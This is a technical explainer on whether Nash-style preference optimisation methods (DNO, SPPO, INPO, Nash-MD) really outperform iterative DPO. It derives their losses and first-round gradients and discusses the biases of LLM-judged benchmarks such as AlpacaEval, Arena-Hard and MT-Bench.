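# Do Nash-style preference methods beat iterative DPO once benchmark artifacts are controlled?

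## What are iterative DPO and Nash-style methods, and how are they scored?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers take a model that already follows instructions, collect comparisons between pairs of responses, and adjust the model to make responses like the winners more probable. Iterative DPO and Nash-style methods are two ways of doing this. Iterative DPO runs direct preference optimisation (DPO) for several rounds, with fresh responses from the model each time. Nash-style methods, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, treat training as a game and aim for a model that wins at least half of its pairwise comparisons against any other model.

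Papers that introduce Nash-style methods generally report higher benchmark scores than iterative DPO. These benchmarks use another language model as the judge, and such judges have known biases, such as favoring long answers. A method can therefore score higher without giving better answers. Working out why a method scored higher requires some knowledge of what each method computes and how each benchmark is scored.

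### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Researchers call the language model a *policy*, written π. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as the winner (y_w) and the other as the loser (y_l).

Most methods connect these labels to the policy through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a single score r(x, y), and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

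$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so A should win about 82 of 100 comparisons. The assumption rules out cycles, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C.

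In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts these scores. They then train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

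DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). They turned this around to express the score through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

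Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference policy and the labelled pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

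In the example of A and B, with A as the winner and β = 0.1, the policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of B by 10, the quantity inside σ becomes 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.20. The implied probability that A is preferred is now 82%, the same as with the scores 2.0 and 0.5. The combined shift of 15 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 3.3 million, but for responses of 300 tokens it comes to only a few hundredths per token, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words).

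In the same example, the loss would also be 0.20 if A had lost 5 and B had lost 20, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Nothing in a single pair stops training at 82%, since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, unless other labels point the other way. Training does slow down, because the gradient weights each pair by the probability that the policy still implies for the wrong order, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 after the change. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

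### The iterative loop

In plain (offline) DPO, developers train once on a fixed set of pairs. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this falls short. To guarantee the best policy, a fixed dataset would have to cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which grows exponentially with length. And as training moves the policy away from its starting point, the responses it now tends to write become rare in the old data. Iterative DPO deals with this by renewing the data:

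1. *Sample.* Developers draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write two or more responses to each. This is on-policy sampling.
2. *Label.* A preference oracle, which may be a person or a model, compares or scores the responses.
3. *Pair.* For each prompt, one response becomes the winner and another the loser. With more than two candidates, a common choice is the best against the worst.
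4. *Train.* Developers minimise the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. *Repeat.* The new policy writes the responses for the next round.

"Iterative DPO" covers many recipes because each step can be done in several ways. Xiong and colleagues keep the initial model as the reference policy throughout, while a concurrent variant by Hoang Tran resets the reference each round to the policy from the previous round. Xiong and colleagues interpret that variant as in effect optimising the reward without the KL penalty, because the reference moves with the policy. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm also allows the second response in a pair to come from a different source than the first, such as the reference policy or a best-of-n variant, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. After the last round, they use a validation set to select the best policy from all rounds.

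Iterative DPO takes more work than offline DPO because every round requires new responses and new labels. However, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that it consistently achieved higher win rates against the model before preference training. Nash-style methods also train on fresh responses, so if the baseline is offline DPO, their advantage could come entirely from the fresh data rather than the game.

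### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed to drop the single score. They begin with a preference model that reads both responses at once and returns P(y ≻ y'|x), which one can think of as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. Averaging over prompts, and over the responses that two policies π and π' write, gives P(π ≻ π'), the probability that π wins a comparison. The goal is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

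$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a two-player game in which the winning probabilities of the two sides always add up to one. When both sides play π*, neither can gain by switching to another policy, and that is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The *Nash policy* wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. In practice researchers add the KL penalty for both players:

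$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each player's score includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the opponent's penalty is added to the player's own score. Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. The guarantee of winning half the comparisons no longer holds exactly, because the equilibrium policy gives up some winning probability to stay near the reference.

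The main argument for Nash-style methods is that a single score cannot represent everything people prefer. In one example, a population of three nearly equal groups compares three responses, A, B and C. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent on the other pairs. Across the population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each about two times in three. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A a little above the rest. A policy that maximises this score always answers A, although B still beats A in nearly two thirds of comparisons. The Nash policy gives each response a probability close to one third. Its probabilities change smoothly as the group sizes change, whereas the reward-maximising policy jumps from one answer to another.

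The example simplifies practice by comparing the Nash policy with a reward maximiser that has no KL penalty, whereas the RLHF objective includes one. With three nearly equal scores and a reasonably large β, the regularised optimum is also a mixture, but it follows the reference policy rather than the balance of groups. If preferences do obey the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest score beats every other at least half the time, so without regularisation both objectives pick the same response.

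Even then, the two objectives can favor different policies when training cannot reach that single best response, because a policy with a higher average score can still lose most comparisons. For example, a policy that scores 10 on 40% of its responses and 0 on the rest averages 4, but under the Bradley–Terry formula it wins only about 43% of comparisons against a policy that always scores 3.

Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model's scores depend on which policy wrote its training responses, because it scores each response individually but relative to that training set. A preference model compares two candidates directly and, given unlimited data, learns how often people prefer one to the other. They grant that with limited data it also depends on the sample. A preference model would be convenient for repeated rounds, since developers could keep extending it instead of fitting a new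 reward model whenever the policy shifts.

The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from the Nash policy. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define it with J as the payoff of the game:

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi) \;-\; \min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi')$$

The first term is the best result any opponent can get against π, and the second is the worst result π can get against any opponent. With three groups of equal size and no KL terms, the policy that always answers A has a gap of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, because an opponent can always answer B. The even mixture has a gap of zero. Nobody can search through all possible opponents for a real language model, so the gap is used mainly in proofs.

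Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, approaches the equilibrium in many small steps. At each step, the current policy generates one response, and a blend of the current and reference policies generates the other. The first response's reward is its estimated probability of winning. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a policy that can be stored as a table of probabilities, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. The proof does not carry over to neural networks.

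They also tried the method on text summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best blend beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, while pure self-play, with no reference policy in the blend, won 48.9%. They caution against reading this as a ranking, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and they had not carefully tuned each method's settings.

The methods at the centre of the later dispute are Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO). They keep the game but replace reinforcement learning with losses on sampled responses, which makes them look much like iterative DPO. Their guarantees differ, which matters because developers normally release a single policy rather than an average of several. Cai and colleagues list DNO and SPPO among the methods whose proofs concern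 the average of the policies from all rounds, and INPO among those whose proofs concern the last policy.

### The oracle and the judge

Each of these experiments uses two models to evaluate responses. The *preference oracle* labels pairs of responses during training, and the *judge* scores the finished policy on a benchmark.

Either family of methods can use almost any oracle. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for iterative DPO, released both a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model. Xiong and colleagues used a reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human labellers, and describe a "self-rewarding" variant by Yuan and colleagues in which the policy's own language model does the labelling. The oracle and the training loss are therefore separate choices. An experiment that changes both at once, say from DPO with a reward model to a Nash-style loss with a stronger preference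 model, cannot show which change raised the score.

In theory, a Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any policy the same network could represent, but only when the oracle decides the comparisons. A benchmark replaces the oracle with a judge, and replaces the range of opponents with one fixed set of answers or with none. A policy can therefore move closer to the equilibrium without scoring higher on the benchmark. It can also score higher because the judge's preferences happen to match the oracle's.

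### The three benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2.0 contains 805 instructions, which its makers chose to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe the scoring procedure in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers, and a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of them with the policy's answer and outputs a probability that the policy's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so GPT-4 Turbo itself scores 50% by construction. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because judges often favour whichever comes first. The length-controlled (LC) win rate is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

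Arena-Hard's prompts come from real conversations on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 of these prompts down to 500 difficult and mostly technical ones. GPT-4-0314, an older version of GPT-4, provides the reference answers. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution first, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It sees every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues turn these into a win rate against the reference model, with a confidence interval, and give clear defeats more weight than narrow ones. The final calculation uses the Bradley–Terry model, so even a method that avoids Bradley–Terry in training may get a score that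 depends on it. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories ranging from writing and role-play to mathematics and coding. In the usual set-up, GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies on a scale of ten, without comparing it to another answer, and the average is the score.

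The benchmarks differ greatly in how well they separate models. Li and colleagues took 20 well-known models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, the LC version of AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. Those 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama-2-70B, whereas a comparison of training methods usually involves two policies trained from the same starting model. Judges are also least reliable when models are close. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters in nearly all non-tied cases when one model was far better, but in only about 70% when the two were close. A gap of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench between a Nash-style policy and an iterative DPO policy is therefore very weak evidence. A gap of one or two points on AlpacaEval is not much better, since the *AlpacaEval* documentation lists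 standard errors of up to 1.7 points for the benchmark's first version.

Even a gap well outside this noise need not mean better answers. Length alone can produce such a gap. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they told it to be as detailed as possible. Formatting also matters. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score fell from 44.5 to 37.5 in a variant of Li and colleagues' test that removed markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. When the oracle is the same model as the judge or a close relative, a policy may learn the judge's particular preferences, an effect known as preference leakage. If researchers test several rounds, settings or random seeds and report the best score, that score will reflect some luck along with any real gain. A Nash-style method's lead can also grow without any change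 in its answers if the iterative DPO baseline gets less tuning, fewer fresh responses, or no access to the gold responses (answers from a stronger model) that the Nash-style method trains on.

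## How does a Nash-style training step differ from an iterative DPO step?

DNO, SPPO and INPO all run the same loop as iterative DPO, so any benefit from the game formulation must come from the loss, the reference policy or the choice of training pairs. The losses look different but are closely related, and under some conditions the first training step of a round has exactly the same direction for all of them.

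### The update behind DNO and SPPO

For a fixed prompt, let w_t(y) be the win rate of a response y against the current policy π_t:

$$w_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}[P(y \succ y')]$$

DNO and SPPO both start from multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for two-player games. Each round multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its win rate:

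$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(w_t(y)/\beta\big)}{Z_t}$$

Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller β means a larger step. (The original papers write η, sometimes for β and sometimes for 1/β.)

Suppose the policy gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and A beats B in 90% of comparisons. Against responses sampled from the policy, A wins 70% of the time, because half of its comparisons are against itself and each counts as half a win. B wins 30%. With β = 0.1, the update multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁴, or about 55, which raises A's probability to 98%.

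This is the RLHF optimum from the previous section, with the win rate against the current policy as the reward and the current policy as the reference. Each round of the game is therefore ordinary KL-regularised reward maximisation, except that the reward changes whenever the policy does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, iterative DPO with a moving reference has the same form, but its reward stays fixed.

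Developers cannot apply the update directly because Z_t, like Z(x) in DPO, takes too much computation, and an exact w_t(y) would require an unlimited number of comparisons. The practical methods differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

### DNO and DNO-Prct

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, remove Z_t as DPO does, by subtracting one response from another. Let s be the difference between two log-ratios:

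$$s(y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

Under the exact update, βs equals w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂). DNO fits this relation with a cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DNO}} = -\sigma(w_1 - w_2)\log\sigma(\beta s) - \sigma(w_2 - w_1)\log\sigma(-\beta s)$$

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two win rates. The loss is DPO's with very soft labels. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so even a response that always wins, paired with one that always loses, gets a label of only σ(1) = 0.73.

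The experiments did not use this loss. Rosset and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect accurate win rates, so their practical version, DNO-Prct, replaces the soft label with a plain 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DNO-Prct}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w,y_l)\big)$$

That is the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. To make the hard label a better approximation, Rosset and colleagues train only on pairs with a wide margin. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses and GPT-4-Turbo supplies a sixth, the gold response. GPT-4-Turbo scores all six on a six-point scale. A winner needs a score of 5 or 6, and the loser must be at least two points lower, or one point lower if the policy wrote the winner. Because each response gets a single score, the labels for a prompt cannot form a cycle, although the theory behind DNO allows cycles.

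Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO-Prct amounts to iterative DPO, and suggest that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium. DNO-Prct uses the same loss as Tran's variant that resets the reference model each round. If DNO-Prct scores higher than such a baseline, the difference must come from the data or the settings.

### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit each response separately instead of subtracting. Taking the logarithm of the update gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = w_t(y)/β − log Z_t. SPPO estimates the win rate by comparing y with K sampled responses, replaces log Z_t with the constant 1/(2β), and minimises the squared error:

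$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{\hat w_t(y) - \tfrac12}{\beta}\right)^2$$

A response that wins exactly half its comparisons should keep its probability. Those above half should become more probable, and those below half less.

The constant is exact only when every response wins half the time, in which case there is nothing to learn. Otherwise log Z_t is larger than 1/(2β), because the average of an exponential exceeds the exponential of the average, so SPPO's targets are too high. For A and B the targets are +2 and −2, and A's target would multiply its probability by 7.4, taking it from 50% to an impossible 369%. A real response starts with a tiny probability, so training will not hit the 100% limit as visibly, but the targets are still biased upwards.

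SPPO's relation to DPO is easiest to see with a single pair and a hard label. Let a and b be β times the log-ratios of the winner and the loser:

| Loss | Formula | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(a − b) | none; falls as the gap grows |
| IPO, first-round INPO | (a − b − ½)² | any a and b with a gap of ½ |
| SPPO | (a − ½)² + (b + ½)² | a = ½ and b = −½ |

With β = 0.1, SPPO's loss is 0.25 if the winner's log-probability rises by 5 and the loser's falls by 10, but 3.25 if the winner's falls by 5 and the loser's by 20. DPO's loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the two changes, which is 15 each time. Wu and colleagues consider this difference important when pairs are scarce, because DPO can widen the gap without making the winner more probable.

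This differs from DPO, but it does not depend on the game. Wu and colleagues show that SPPO resembles a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, with the win rate as the reward and a constant baseline of ½. A developer could fit separate targets in the same way using scores from an ordinary reward model.

### INPO and IPO

INPO needs no estimates of win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, work with the regularised game, so their update also contains the initial policy π_ref:

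$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \exp\big(w_t(y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\beta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\beta}$$

The anchor to π_t keeps each step small, and the anchor to π_ref keeps the policy from drifting away over many rounds. The loss compares a pair's log-ratio with both anchors:

$$h_t(y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \frac{\tau}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} - \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

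$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{INPO}} = \left(h_t(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Every pair has the same target, 1/(2β), however clear the preference, but averaging recovers the win rates. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability P, the target for h_t(y₁, y₂) is +1/(2β) with probability P and −1/(2β) otherwise, which averages (P − ½)/β. Because h_t is always one number for y₁ minus one number for y₂, a least-squares fit cannot fit each pair separately and has to balance each response's results across all its opponents. The solution is h_t(y₁, y₂) = (w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂))/β, the exact update. This works only if both responses are independent draws from the current policy, a condition that Zhang and colleagues call crucial.

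In their experiments, β is 0.005 and τ is a third of that. The target is therefore 100, or about 0.17 per token when spread evenly over two responses of 300 tokens each.

If τ is zero, π_ref drops out, h_t becomes s, and the loss is (s − 1/(2β))². This is the Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) loss, which Azar and colleagues designed for fixed datasets, except that the reference is reset every round. The same holds in the first round for any τ, because π_t and π_ref are still the same policy and their weights add up to one. INPO therefore differs from repeated IPO only through its anchor to the initial policy, which takes effect from the second round. When Zhang and colleagues removed that anchor, INPO lost only one to two points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a small part of its reported lead over iterative DPO.

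The anchor determines how long old results count. With τ/β = 1/3, three rounds give, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{\pi_4(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(w_3(y) + \tfrac{2}{3}w_2(y) + \tfrac{4}{9}w_1(y)\Big)$$

Without the anchor, all three win rates would count in full, and the total would keep growing each round. INPO thus lies between iterative DPO with a fixed reference and iterative DPO with a moving one.

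### Sampling from a mixture: Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Nash-MD's blend of the current and reference policies is a geometric mixture with weight α on the reference:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}$$

With α = τ/β, the exact Nash-MD update multiplies the blend by exp(P(y ≻ π_α)/β), while INPO multiplies the same blend by exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/β). The updates differ only in the opponent, and INPO's opponent, π_t, is much easier to sample from.

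Sampling exactly from the blend would require a sum over all responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore mixes the two policies one token at a time, averaging their log-probabilities for the next token and renormalising. The resulting distribution differs from the exact blend because it cannot account for disagreement about later tokens. For example, if two policies agree on an opening sentence but disagree about everything that can follow it, the exact blend makes that opening less probable.

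In the practical version of Nash-MD, with y from the current policy and y' from the blend, the policy moves in the direction

$$\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

Only the probability of y changes directly. Calandriello and colleagues introduced IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the blend and applies the IPO loss to the pair, with the initial policy as the reference. At α = 0 it becomes online IPO, which samples both responses from the current policy at every training step. They prove that online IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play in the regularised game. So IPO, which was derived without a game, becomes a Nash-style method just by training on fresh samples.

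For α above zero, Nash-MD and IPO-MD have different gradients but settle at the same policy, the best response to the blend. The blend, rather than the trained policy, is then the equilibrium of the game, and its regularisation strength is τ/(1 − α). This is 14% stronger than τ at α = 0.125, the value that worked best for both methods.

### The first gradient of a round

At the start of a round the policy being trained equals π_t. Assume that developers have reset the reference to π_t and draw both responses of each pair independently from it. Every log-ratio is then zero, so s = 0, and the gradients for one labelled pair are

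$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta s)\,\nabla s = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla s, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{INPO}} = 2\Big(s - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)\nabla s = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla s$$

with ∇s = ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l). The INPO formula is for the first round.

The next step is to average over pairs. A sampled response y ends up as the winner with probability w_t(y) and as the loser with probability 1 − w_t(y), and each pair contains two responses. Hence

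$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla s] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[(2w_t(y) - 1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = 4\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[w_t(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = 4g$$

The −1 disappears because ∇log π(y) averages zero under the policy. The remaining vector g is the gradient of P(π ≻ π_t), the win rate against the current policy. SPPO's gradient for one response is −(2/β)(w_t(y) − ½)∇log π(y), which averages to a multiple of g as well, and for the same reason the error in SPPO's constant does no harm at this point. The results are:

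| Method | Average gradient of the loss at the start of a round |
|---|---|
| DPO with reset reference | −2β g |
| SPPO | −(2/β) g |
| INPO, first round | −(4/β) g |

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so all three methods start by raising the win rate against the current policy. Their first steps differ only in length, by a constant factor that optimisers such as Adam largely cancel because they divide by the recent size of the gradient. The derivation does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so the first step of DPO has this direction even if preferences form cycles.

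Even here, the methods can differ depending on how the oracle assigns labels. If it always labels the more likely winner as the winner, instead of drawing the label at random, then w_t(y) in the DPO and INPO formulas becomes the share of opponents that y beats more often than not. SPPO uses the probabilities themselves, so it still distinguishes a narrow preference from a clear one.

From the second round on, the gradient also depends on the reference policy. INPO's gradient at the start of a later round is −(4/β) times the gradient of P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π‖π_ref), so it includes a pull back towards the initial policy. Iterative DPO with a fixed reference gives each pair less weight the better the policy already fits it. If preferences obeyed the Bradley–Terry model and the first round had fitted them perfectly, its gradient in the second round would be zero, while a method that resets its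 reference would start the round with a full-strength gradient. Two versions of iterative DPO can therefore differ more from each other than one of them differs from SPPO.

### Logistic and squared losses

The methods differ as soon as the log-ratios move away from zero. If A beats B in 90% of comparisons, DPO settles where σ(βs) = 0.9, or βs ≈ 2.2, while the squared loss of IPO and INPO settles at βs = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. When preferences are close to even, DPO moves s about four times as far as the squared loss does at the same β. As preferences approach certainty, the value of βs where DPO settles grows without limit, but under the squared loss it never exceeds ½.

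Training data usually contain one hard label per pair. With such a label, the logistic loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, but the squared loss rises once the gap passes its target. The squared loss therefore limits how far a single label can move the policy.

Part of this difference is scale, which tuning can remove. With a β four or five times larger than IPO's, DPO takes steps of about the same size for moderate preferences. When Calandriello and colleagues tried five values of β from 0.1 to 10, the best was 1 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO, so a comparison that gives both losses the same β is unfair. Even with those best values, IPO won 61% of comparisons against DPO in their summarisation test, so scale may not explain all of the difference.

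The losses also lead to different end points when the reference stays fixed. If A and B start out equally probable and τ = 1, the Nash policy of the regularised game chooses A 60% of the time, while online DPO settles at 90%. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the end points coincide only if the preference is even. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, meaning that the expected gradient there is zero.

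### Best-of-K against worst-of-K

INPO's experiments do not meet the condition that pairs be independent. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses and run a tournament of eleven comparisons. They train on the tournament's winner and loser as a pair, but drop the pair if the winner does not also beat the loser directly.

If the oracle ranks K responses without noise, a response comes first when it beats the K − 1 others and last when it loses to all of them. The average gradient at the start of the round then becomes a multiple of

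$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla s] = K\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\big(w_t(y)^{K-1} - (1-w_t(y))^{K-1}\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

For K = 2, this is the earlier result. For K = 8, the weight is concentrated on responses with extreme win rates. A response with a 95% win rate counts about 26 times as much as one with 60%, compared with 4.5 times for independent pairs. Training therefore favours responses that can come first out of eight, which is related to, but different from, having a high average win rate.

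The selection of pairs affects DPO and first-round INPO equally. Both gradients are multiples of ∇s for any set of pairs, so with a reset reference and the same pairs, the two methods still start in the same direction. But the selection undermines the claim that INPO computes the game's update. With a noise-free ranking, the best and worst of eight responses differ in win rate by 7/9 on average, so the exact update would put their log-ratios about 156 apart. The loss instead targets a gap of 100 for every pair. Averaging over pairs should correct this, but only if the pairs are drawn at random.

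DNO-Prct moves further from the theory because it adds gold responses from GPT-4-Turbo. When a gold response is the winner, the gradient raises the probability of text that the policy did not generate, so the step partly trains the policy to imitate a stronger model.

### Are the methods equivalent to DPO?

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) claims a much broader equivalence. Its algorithm, Opal, rewrites a loss as a margin between two responses followed by a few standard operations, such as multiplying by a weight or applying the logistic function. The loss has a unique standard form if the margin is a difference between two scores, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the final function always rises or always falls. Opal found such a form for 25 of 33 methods. It put SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO and DNO in the same class as DPO, and IPO and IPO-MD in a class of their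 own.

"Equivalent" here means that two methods rank responses the same way and make the same optimal decisions. Gaikwad notes that equivalent methods can have different gradients and end up with different parameters, but also states that they share the same optimal policy. The example of A and B contradicts the last claim for online DPO and the regularised game, since both prefer A, but one gives it a probability of 90% and the other 60%.

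The classes do not follow a consistent rule. Opal's identifier for each class includes the final function, so the squared losses of INPO and SPPO should separate them from DPO. But Gaikwad's proof of equivalence compares only the scores, and by that standard IPO belongs in DPO's class because it has the same scores. Neither rule can put INPO with DPO and leave IPO out, because first-round INPO is IPO. A squared loss also falls and then rises, so strictly speaking it fails the third condition and should have no standard form.

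Gaikwad's treatment of SPPO suggests how this happened. Gaikwad describes SPPO as a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs, writes down a margin equal to a − b, and arrives at DPO. But the loss that Wu and colleagues minimise doesn't depend on a − b alone, since it can be 0.25 or 3.25 for the same gap. The practical form of Nash-MD weights one response by its own advantage. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, has the same structure, and Gaikwad treats it as outside the framework there. The paper includes INPO and DNO in its results table but doesn't give a derivation for either. The verdict is correct for DNO-Prct, which uses the DPO loss.

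A narrower equivalence does hold. Let f(y) be β times the log-ratio of y after DPO has fully minimised its loss on independent pairs with a reset reference. Setting the DPO gradient in Calandriello and colleagues to zero gives

$$w_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\sigma\big(f(y) - f(y')\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side increases with f(y), so the response with the higher win rate always gets the larger boost. The same ordering holds for SPPO and for INPO without its anchor to the initial policy. Within one round, these methods therefore favour the same responses but to different degrees. Over several rounds they can diverge, because different step sizes produce different policies, which become the opponents in the next round.

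### What the convergence proofs cover

| Method | Policy covered by the proof | Main requirements | Changes in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | last | exact blend, policy stored as a table | token-by-token blend, neural network |
| DNO | average over all rounds | accurate win rates as soft labels | hard labels, selected pairs, gold responses |
| SPPO | average over all rounds | exact win rates and Z_t | estimated win rates, constant in place of log Z_t |
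| INPO | average, or last if β grows each round | exact update, bounded log-ratios | fixed β, best-against-worst pairs |
| IPO-MD | none (only the end point is known) | exact blend | token-by-token blend |

Using the average policy over all rounds means picking one of the saved policies at random for each response. Rosset and colleagues call this unrealistic to deploy and instead keep the policy from the round that does best on validation data. They note that DNO could be extended to the regularised game with a guarantee for the last policy, but DNO-Prct does not use that extension.

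SPPO's theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy by a constant times 1/√T after T rounds. INPO has a similar bound for its average. For INPO's last policy, Zhang and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_T) \le \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

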